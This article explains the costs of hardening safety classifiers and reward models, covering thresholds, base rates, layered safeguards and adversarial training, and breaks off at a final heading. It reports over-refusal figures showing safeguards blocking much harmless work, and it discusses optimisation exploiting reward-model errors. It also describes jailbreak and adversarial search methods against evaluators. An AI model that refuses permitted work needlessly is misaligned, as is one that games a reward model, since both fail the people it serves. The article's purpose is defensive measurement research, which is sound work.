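# The costs of making safety classifiers and reward models robust: false positives, lost accuracy and computing overhead

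## What is being hardened, and what it can cost

A safety classifier is a program that reads a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, and estimates whether the text is harmful. A reward model is a program that reads an answer and scores how good it is. Developers use classifiers to control what a deployed system will answer, and reward models to train systems or to choose among their outputs. Most evaluators of both kinds are now language models adapted to judge text instead of writing it. Both kinds make mistakes that an attacker, or sometimes just the training process, can find and exploit.

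Hardening is any change that makes an evaluator harder to fool, such as training it on attacks, blocking at a lower level of suspicion, or adding layers of checks. A hardened evaluator can also block harmless requests, reject good outputs, judge ordinary text less accurately and use more computing power. These drawbacks arise in different ways and affect different people, so a measurement of one is a poor guide to the others.

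### Two evaluators at work

Suppose someone pastes a blood test into a chatbot and asks what the high iron reading means. Before the main model answers, a classifier scores the question from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to fall in a forbidden category, such as help with biological weapons. The score is very low, so the question goes through. If another user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen in bulk, the score is close to 1, and the system refuses or breaks off its answer. It may instead use a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a fallback for biology questions sent to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models.

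Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one classifier on the request and another on the answer. The answer classifier updates its score after every token (a word or a piece of one), and the system stops the answer as soon as the score goes over the limit. A "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content, defines what counts as harmful. It permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model writes many examples of both kinds of content, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

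A reward model estimates how much a person would like an answer, not whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. Suppose a user wants a polite note to a landlord about a broken boiler. The system drafts four notes, the reward model scores them 1.1, 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3, and the user sees the second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard way to build a reward model, which is to remove the last layer of a language model so that it outputs one number instead of words, then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one.

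*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula for turning a reward model's scores into a preference. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the implied probability that a person prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is always between 0 and 1. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 imply 82%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, which in this example is 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if the person picked B. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. So unlike a classifier's 0.9, which is at least supposed to be a probability, a reward model's 0.9 means very little until one knows what other answers to the same prompt would score.

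Developers use reward scores to pick training data and to moderate live answers, but the most demanding use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the main model's starting behaviour.

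The two evaluators overlap, because a safety classifier can also do a reward model's job of choosing among outputs. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect sentences in which a story character gets hurt, and used it to filter the drafts of a story-writing model. When the classifier rejected a draft, the model wrote another.

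### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

A system acts on a score only when it is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. Google's tutorial *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether a request is harmful and whether the system blocks it. The counts below are invented and show the results for one classifier at two thresholds, on the same 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

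| Outcome | What happens | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct block | The system blocks a harmful request | 80 | 95 |
| Miss (false negative) | The system lets a harmful request through | 20 | 5 |
| False positive | The system blocks a harmless request | 50 | 400 |
| Correct pass | The system lets a harmless request through | 9,850 | 9,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 makes the classifier stricter without changing any request's score. The miss rate (misses as a share of all harmful requests) falls from 20% to 5%, but the false positive rate (false positives as a share of all harmless requests) rises from about 0.5% to about 4%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss would do and on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

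For a safety classifier, a "positive" is the harmful content it is meant to detect. Work on reward models often treats a good answer as the positive, so a "false positive" there is a bad answer with a high score. Below, a false positive is always a harmless request or a good output treated as bad, and a miss is always something bad that gets through.

### Adversarial training

A stricter threshold is the cheapest way to harden a classifier. Adversarial training takes more work, since it changes the scores themselves. In outline:

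1. Train the evaluator on ordinary labelled examples.
2. Attack it, looking for inputs it gets wrong.
3. Give those inputs their correct labels and add them to the training data.
4. Train again and return to step 2, until the attacks stop working or the budget runs out.

Most of the effort goes into the second step. Ziegler and colleagues hired contractors to write story snippets in a web interface that displayed the classifier's score. Contractors could submit a snippet once its score dropped below 0.05, provided they believed it contained an injury. A language model then paraphrased the successful snippets to produce more examples. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements.

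Attacking a reward model takes a different search, because the target is a bad answer with a high score and no human can read enough answers to find many. Bukharin and colleagues automated the search by using reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. It learns to write answers that the target reward model scores above its average for that prompt and that a second reward model scores very low. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the answer is unlike anything in the training data, and probably poor. Each such answer goes into the training data as the loser of a pair, with an ordinary, decent answer as the winner. They add about 1,000 of these pairs, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one in turn. This avoids labeling the new pairs by hand, but only by assuming that the unusual answer is worse.

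Clean performance is how well the evaluator does on inputs that nobody has altered to fool it. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still gets right when an attacker may alter them within stated limits. For images, the limit is usually a small change to the pixels, but text has no similarly natural way to measure how much an input has changed. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that censored a forbidden word in plain English but missed it when it was drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters. The two prompts look nothing alike, even though they have the same meaning. A robustness figure for a text classifier therefore covers only particular kinds of attack, and an attacker can use others.

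### Why a small error rate may not be small enough

Most classifiers can make occasional errors and still be useful. A spam filter that misses 1% of spam, for example, is a good one. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for what they called high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even a single catastrophic failure while the system is in use. Ordinary training does not achieve this by itself, because some failures come from inputs unlike the training data, including those an adversary designs, and others are too rare to appear in training.

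Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a classifier misses one disguised request in 1,000, at random. An attacker who tries 1,000 disguises has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Cutting the miss rate to one in 100,000 lowers that chance to 1%. Real attackers should succeed more often, since they can learn from each failure.

Sharma and colleagues aim to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a domain. They consider these the serious danger. They argue that a single leaked answer gives a non-expert little help towards a chemical or biological weapon, because the work has many steps and a non-expert cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Preventing universal jailbreaks is easier than preventing every failure, and probably causes fewer false positives and takes less computing.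 The weakness of this standard is its assumption that partial help is worth little, which is less obviously true for an attacker who already has some training.

Reward models have the same problem even without an attacker, because choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts has the same effect. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. A system that writes a single draft shows nonsense once in 1,000 times, while one that writes 1,000 drafts and keeps the top scorer shows nonsense 63% of the time.

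Training on the scores has a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this to a shift in distribution. The reward model learned from one set of answers, but optimisation moves the main model towards answers that were rare or absent in that set, and accuracy on the original answers doesn't guarantee accuracy on the new ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training. The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, because maximising the score then leads to the bad answer. Giving a bad answer a middling score can also do harm, because the main model can stall at similar answers.

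How robust an evaluator needs to be depends a good deal on where it is used in development. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that when a helper model supplies the training signal, training rewards the main model for exploiting the helper. The "adversary" may be just the routine that adjusts the main model's parameters to increase reward. An evaluator that only inspects a finished model faces less pressure, though some returns if developers use its verdict to decide whether to restart a training run.

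### Four costs

The most visible drawback for users is that the system blocks harmless requests. This is usually called over-refusal, a term that also covers refusals by the main model itself. A fallback reduces the harm to the user but doesn't remove it. Developers may deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Whether a block counts as a false positive also depends on who is judging. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom, and a request for help with similar research could be for medicine or for something much worse. Anthropic blocks such dual-use requests on purpose and counts a false positive only when the classifier flags content outside its intended scope. A pharmacologist whose project was blocked would count that as a false positive too. A developer can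 therefore report a low false positive rate while blocking a lot of legitimate work.

Rejecting good outputs has different effects, even though the evaluator may be making the same mistake. When a filter checks drafts before the user sees them, the generator replaces a rejected draft with another, and the user may never notice. The system has to generate extra drafts and loses whatever quality or variety the rejected ones had. This loss has to be measured differently, so Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare filtered with unfiltered outputs, where a 50% preference for the filtered ones means no loss of quality. In RLHF, there may be no second draft to make up for the mistake, and a low score for a good answer trains the main model to write fewer answers like it.

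Lost clean performance means that the evaluator itself has become worse at telling good from bad on ordinary text, and no choice of threshold will fully repair that. The FAR.AI essay calls this loss a "robustness tax". Suppose a classifier could catch 95% of ordinary harmful requests while blocking 4% of harmless ones. If it has to block 6% of harmless requests to catch the same 95% after adversarial training, the tax is two percentage points. NIST says that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean data.

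The remaining cost is computing, both in training and in use. Adversarial training is expensive because someone has to generate the attacks and retrain, but the developer pays for that once per version. Inference overhead recurs with every query. It is the extra computing a safeguard adds, as a share of the cost of running the guarded model, so if an answer costs one cent to produce and the classifiers add a fifth of a cent, the overhead is 20%. The safeguard can also delay the answer. Sharma and colleagues treat low overhead and latency, a low false positive rate, and the ability to show an answer while the model is still writing it as separate conditions for a usable safeguard.

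Developers can often reduce one of these costs by increasing another. For example, if a second, more compute-intensive classifier rechecks whatever the first one flags, the system will wrongly block fewer harmless requests but use more computing. A claim that hardening was nearly free should therefore come with figures for all four costs, particularly if it is used to decide whether very high reliability is worth a developer's money.

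### Telling a stricter threshold from a better model

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes estimating a probability, such as the chance of rain, from deciding how to act on it, such as whether to take an umbrella. A doctor screening for tumours may want to act on a probability far below one half, since missing a cancer is much worse than ordering a further test. Moving the cut-off doesn't require retraining or change the model's scores, but developers should choose it on data that the model did not train on.

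The effects of a stricter threshold and of adversarial training need to be measured separately, because they are easy to confuse. Adversarial training can raise all of a classifier's scores, including those for harmless requests. If developers keep the old threshold, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests and looks less accurate, though resetting the threshold might undo most of the damage. If they instead reset the threshold to hold refusals constant, any real loss of accuracy shows up as more missed harmful requests, which someone who looks only at refusals will not see.

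A classifier can look more robust merely by refusing more, so a comparison of robustness should hold the refusal rate or output quality fixed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two classifier systems after setting the thresholds of both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Ziegler and colleagues instead gave each of their classifiers the strictest threshold that kept output quality above a set minimum.

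Developers can also change the rules that define harm and retrain on new labels, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology classifier. If false positives then fall, the classifier may have improved, the developer may now permit more, or both, and readers can't tell which from the refusal rate alone. Reward models in RLHF have no threshold to reset because every score is used in training, so any error that hardening adds to the scores directly affects the model trained on them.

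## How a cautious threshold produces false positives

In the example above, the classifier caught 80% of harmful requests and blocked about 0.5% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.2, it caught 95% of harmful requests and blocked about 4% of harmless ones. Plotting the share of harmful requests caught against the share of harmless requests blocked at every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from a threshold so high that the system blocks nothing to one so low that it blocks everything. Changing only the threshold can only move the system along this curve.

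A better classifier has a higher curve. For example, it might catch 90% of harmful requests instead of 80% while still blocking 0.5% of harmless ones. The developer could use the improvement to reduce misses, false positives or both. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

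The curve has an upper limit. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that scores a text by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the text is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If the likelihoods are correct, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test catches more harmful requests at the same false positive rate. Real classifiers can only estimate the likelihoods. Even exact likelihoods would leave errors, because a pharmacologist and a poisoner can type the same question about snake venom, and no score computed from the text alone can separate them.

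Published results can often look like better detection when a system has only traded more false positives for fewer missed attacks. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model grade each request from 0 to 100 for malice, then grade it again for harmlessness. With the two grades combined, the system let through 2.51% of attack prompts and blocked 1.91% of harmless ones. Without the harmlessness grade, it looked better on attacks, letting through only 1.16%, but it blocked 29.26% of harmless prompts. QGuard, another system in the same comparison, stopped every attack but blocked nearly 100% of harmless prompts.

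A low false positive rate can also be misleading. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) ran three classifiers on 1,805 harmless prompts. Meta's Llama Guard rejected 33, GradSafe three and JBShield one. The paper attributes the two lower figures to more permissive rules rather than generally better detection.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Let C_false be the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and letting the request through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss, which rearranges to:

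p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false positive, the system should block anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A request just above that threshold is harmless about 999 times in 1,000, but the system should still block it. So a classifier can produce many false positives while working as intended, because its developer is much more worried about misses.

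The harm from each kind of error can change. A fallback, like the one for Claude Fable 5, makes a false positive less harmful because the user still gets some answer. This lowers the right-hand side of the rule, so a developer who adds a fallback has a reason to flag more requests. The harm also varies between requests, and a developer who uses a single threshold has to average over these differences.

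The rule only works if scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about a tenth of the requests scored 0.1 are harmful. Most scores aren't calibrated that well. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models, which are language models trained as general-purpose safety classifiers. The average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy was 9 percentage points for their own LLaDA-Guard, 14 for the largest Qwen3Guard and 26 for the smaller Granite Guardian. With errors that large, a developer can't set the threshold to 0.001 and expect the rule to hold.

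Calibration also depends on the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful equal its likelihood ratio times the prior odds. A classifier calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives a score of 0.99 when the likelihood ratio is 99. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, a request with that score has a probability of harm of 99/100,098, or about 0.1%, which is borderline under the cost ratio of 999 to 1.

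Lek and colleagues note that developers often don't know the true mix of traffic. A common workaround is to pick a tolerable rate of false positives and set the threshold to match, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they fixed refusals at 0.1% of WildChat. This choice still implies a ratio between the harm of a false positive and the harm of a missed attack, even if nobody has written it down.

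### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a classifier screens 10 million queries, of which 100 are harmful, and catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table shows the results at two false positive rates, which roughly match the production refusal rates Anthropic has reported for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers.

| | 0.05% of harmless queries flagged | 0.38% of harmless queries flagged |
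|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful queries missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless queries blocked | about 5,000 | about 38,000 |
| Harmless blocks per harmful one | about 53 | about 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.25% |

Most blocks are wrong in both cases, even though both error rates sound small. The classifier at 0.05% is still better than no classifier if a miss is more than 53 times as bad as a false positive, and most people would consider help with a biological weapon far worse than that.

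However, the average number of harmless queries blocked per catch is the wrong number for choosing between thresholds, because it can be low even when catching a few more harmful queries means blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose the developer could catch two more of the harmful queries by letting the false positive rate rise from 0.05% to 0.38%. The change would block about 33,000 more harmless queries, or 16,500 for each extra catch.

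This problem is hard to see in test results because test sets contain so much harmful material. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on a set in which 57% of the prompts were unsafe. One of the best, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of the safe ones, and 92% of its flags were correct. If its error rates stayed the same on the 10 million queries above, it would catch about 90 harmful queries and block 911,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

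Because harm is rare and nearly every flag is false, a developer can estimate the false positive rate from the share of traffic flagged, without labelling anything. The 95 correct blocks add less than 0.001 percentage points to that estimate. The method relies on the assumption that harm is rare, and it doesn't settle whether a particular dual-use request should count as harmless.

### Per query, per session, per token

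A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing its unit, such as an exchange or a session. If flags are independent and the rate is 0.05% per exchange, a session of 100 harmless exchanges has a probability of 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 4.9%, of containing at least one false positive. At 0.38% per exchange, the probability is about 32%. The rate per session is probably more relevant to someone using an AI system on a long coding task, particularly if a single block can stop the whole task.

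False positives are unlikely to be independent, because a session tends to stay on one topic. If they come in batches of ten within a session, the average rate per exchange is still 0.05%, but only about 0.5% of sessions contain any. In the extreme case, where the classifier flags either every exchange in a session or none, that share falls to 0.05%. Clustering therefore concentrates false positives on fewer users, so a virologist could find the system nearly unusable even though the average rate is tiny.

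The same problem appears at a smaller scale when a classifier checks an answer as the model writes it. *PGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a guard that can score every token for 29 categories of risk. It flags a token if the score in any category exceeds that category's threshold, so an answer of 500 tokens has 14,500 chances to trigger a flag. These chances are far from independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. A developer still has to measure false positives on whole answers, because the rate per token could be far lower than the rate per answer.

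### What extra layers add

Developers often put several safeguards around a model and let any one of them block a request. If two layers each block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% if they make exactly the same mistakes, 1.99% if their mistakes are independent, and 2% if they never overlap. In general, independent layers with false positive rates f₁, f₂ and so on have a combined rate of 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…, which rises with every layer. (A cascade that blocks only when a second classifier agrees with the first has the opposite effect.)

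Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured false refusals with seven safeguard layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. They counted a false refusal whenever a filter blocked a harmless prompt or the model declined to answer it. Two of the layers are probes, very small classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

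| System | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for improbable text | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 8% | 16% |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 15% | 17% |
| Vote over slightly altered copies of the prompt | 20% | 31% |
| Probe on a middle layer of the model | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
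| System prompt that encourages refusal | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, predicted from the separate results | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, actually assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

The prediction counts a prompt as refused if at least one layer refused it when tested alone. It is well below the 81% that Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate for independent layers, so the layers share many mistakes. The 81% is somewhat too high because it counts the bare model's refusals once for every layer. Counting them once gives about 68%, assuming that every defended version also refuses the eight prompts the bare model refuses.

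The assembled system did much worse than either figure. It refused 23 of the 100 matched prompts that no layer had refused on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to some layers changing the input to later ones. The system prompt alters the context in which the model answers, the vote replaces the user's prompt with altered copies, and the probes then read activations from a changed generation. A developer who measures each layer separately and adds up the results would miss this effect.

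Most of these refusals added very little safety. Against the main attack in the study, the guard model alone cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, and the full stack lowered it only one more point, to 2%. In a second attack, 19% of attempts got past the guard model alone, so there may be more reason to add layers than the first test suggests.

The exact percentages aren't a reliable forecast for commercial systems. The 83% comes from only 100 matched prompts, so its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, and a company would presumably tune its layers together. The results also depend heavily on the model being guarded. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, the model refused 50% of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench sample before they added any safeguards, and it refused everything with all seven layers.

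### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually measure false positives with harmless prompts that look harmful. The best-known collection, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and over-refusal is the share of the safe ones that the system refuses (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which is about failing an exam. OR-Bench and PHTest use similar prompts, including one in PHTest about how to kill a mosquito. NotInject tests for a different kind of false alarm, using harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI inside other text.

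Researchers can instead test classifiers on ordinary conversations, such as those in WildChat, and companies can also use their own traffic. These are closer to what users experience, but someone has to decide which conversations were harmless.

Even on a fixed set of prompts, the measured refusal rate depends on how researchers identify refusals. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) applied two methods to the same answers to XSTest's unsafe prompts. A search for stock opening phrases classified 53.5% of the answers as refusals, while WildGuard, a guard model that can also detect refusals, classified 97.5% as refusals. A system trained to stop using stock phrases could therefore appear to refuse much less without becoming more helpful.

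Reported false positive rates also depend on whether a study counts a classifier's flags or the whole system's failures to answer. *HE-Guardrail* found that Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's system, which used the same type of guard model, refused 35% of its OR-Bench sample. The answering model's own refusals account for 16 of those 35 percentage points. Some of the remaining difference may arise because their guard checked answers as well as prompts and because the two studies used different samples.

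Subtracting the refusals a model makes without a safeguard gives a fairer estimate of how many false positives the safeguard adds. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a model refused 15.56% of the safe XSTest prompts with a defence called ReFuse and 12.22% with no defence. ReFuse therefore added about three percentage points.

### Guard-model scores in 2026

Lek and colleagues ran their 13 guard models on the prompts that PHTest's annotators had marked as harmless. The table shows the false positives for ten of these models, along with each model's average F1 score on six other benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe text. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

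| Guard model | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 on mixed benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10.2% | 74.6 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 19.7% | 83.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3 |
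| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |

ShieldGemma 27B has the fewest false positives, but its F1 is too low to make it a good example to follow. Among the models with an F1 above 80, false positive rates range from 12% to 27%. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest rate in that group, and WildGuard, the model closest to it on F1, flags almost twice as many harmless prompts. This suggests that the two models differ in more than their thresholds, although only a comparison of their full curves could confirm it. Some of the other differences do come from settings. For example, Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode because it performed best that way.

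They think many of these false positives come from how guard models learn. A typical guard is trained to predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe", and can do well by reacting to a few alarming phrases. To test this, they revealed each XSTest prompt to the guards a tenth at a time. The conventional guards often went from rating a prompt as probably safe to rating it as almost certainly unsafe when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase to another part of the prompt could reverse the verdict. The scores from LLaDA-Guard, which has to account for every word of the text, changed more gradually.

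On NotInject, Granite Guardian's false positive rate rose from 1.8% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.6% on prompts with three. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma had no false positives. Granite Guardian's false positives on the three-trigger prompts had an average confidence of 71%, so a somewhat higher threshold would probably avoid many of them. WildGuard's one false positive on the two-trigger prompts had a confidence of 99%, so hardly any usable threshold would avoid it.

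Guards that reason before answering can make fewer mistakes on safe prompts that contain alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes Arbiter, which develops a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt and then compares them. Arbiter flagged 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. A harmless reading helps with questions such as how to "kill" a computer process, where the context makes the meaning clear.

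Guard models' rankings can reverse between studies. Wu and colleagues, who took their safe prompts from WildChat, report that the ShieldGemma models blocked far too much safe content, with many more false positives than misses, while WildGuard erred towards misses. Lek and colleagues' results on PHTest appear to show the reverse for both. The prompts differ, and the teams may have converted ShieldGemma's output into verdicts differently, but neither study explains the conflict. A developer choosing a guard model would do well to test it on their own traffic at the threshold they plan to use.

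### Tricky prompts and ordinary use

XSTest and OR-Bench deliberately include prompts that a classifier is likely to get wrong, which are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose one request in 1,000 resembles an XSTest prompt, and a classifier flags 20% of those and 0.01% of everything else. Its overall false positive rate is then about 0.03%, more than 600 times lower than its rate on the XSTest-like prompts. To convert one rate into the other, a developer would need to know how common such requests are, which the benchmarks don't measure.

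The gap can also be much smaller. *HE-Guardrail* reports that Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of the OR-Bench prompts and 1.4% of 805 everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval collection. At 1.4%, a service that received 10 million harmless queries would wrongly block about 140,000. A general-purpose guard has many more ways to raise a false alarm than a classifier that screens only for help with weapons.

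A threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts can block far more of another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle-layer probe to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. It blocked 1.8% of that collection, 15% of the OR-Bench sample and 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Their early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart (area under the curve 0.87) than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64), so it had apparently learned to recognise topics more than harm.

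Low refusal rates on ordinary prompts can hide false positives on sensitive topics. *Beyond the Prompt* tested two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, that on average refused fewer than 1% of questions about science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, however, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. A crime novelist or a nurse asking about overdoses might therefore encounter refusals every day that someone who only asks for help with code would rarely see.

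The benchmarks are also too small to measure the rates that production systems aim for. If a classifier flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its true false-positive rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless prompts without a single flag. The prompts also have to come from the field the classifier covers. A classifier for biological weapons is unlikely to flag a question about bombing an exam, so it could score perfectly on XSTest and still block much of a virologist's work. Measuring its false-positive rate on that work would take several thousand harmless questions from virologists.

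## Why training against attacks can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

A stricter threshold only moves a classifier along its ROC curve, but adversarial training changes the curve and can make it worse. Researchers first studied this loss of performance on ordinary inputs in image classifiers, where an attack usually changes each pixel very slightly, and their theory explains why it can occur. The effect on chat models trained against attacks has mostly been different. They score about as well as before on tests of knowledge but refuse more harmless requests.

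### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018). Each input is a list of numbers and belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. The first number, the reliable feature, equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other numbers is a weak feature, equal to the class multiplied by a small constant, η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

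Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature gives the right class 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average is typically about three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses the reliable feature.

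An attacker who can shift every number by up to 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, which lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same shift only turns the reliable feature from 1 into 0.94, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses only that feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

A compromise between the two classifiers doesn't help much. Suppose that when the reliable feature and the average disagree, the classifier follows the average a fraction q of the time. Without an attacker, disagreements come almost entirely from the 5% of inputs whose reliable feature is wrong, so clean accuracy is about 95% + 5% × q. An attacker can create a disagreement on the other 95% by flipping the weak features. The classifier is then right only when it follows the reliable feature, so robust accuracy is 95%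 × (1 − q). Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 raises clean accuracy from 96% to 99% but lowers robust accuracy from 76% to 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, even with unlimited data.

Ordinary training of a standard linear classifier on this task provably leads to the fragile solution, with clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight and reaches 95% on both measures.

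Words can act as weak features in a text classifier. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that classifiers for prompt injection had learned to use words such as "ignore" as a shortcut to the label "malicious". The effect of these trigger words seems to accumulate, which would explain why Lek and colleagues found that Granite Guardian's false positives on NotInject rose with the number of trigger words. An attacker can easily avoid the word "ignore", so a robust classifier would have to rely on it less and would lose whatever accuracy the word added on ordinary inputs.

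### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for an attacker to push them across.

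One toy example is a line divided into stripes that alternate between two classes, each stripe as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A classifier that learns the stripes perfectly has no natural error, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that calls everything positive is wrong on half of the inputs, but an attacker can't change its output, so its natural and robust error are both 50%. Similarly, a safety classifier that blocks everything can't be fooled by a disguised harmful request, but it also blocks every harmless one.

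Their training method, TRADES, minimises the average of this quantity over the training examples:

loss on the ordinary input + (1/λ) × the largest difference in output that an allowed alteration can cause

The first term reduces natural error, and the second makes the classifier's output change less around each example, which pushes the boundary away from that example. The weight 1/λ sets their relative importance. The table shows the weight's effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

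| Weight on robustness (1/λ) | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

As the weight rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points but raises robust accuracy by only 0.4. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

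### Whether the loss is inevitable

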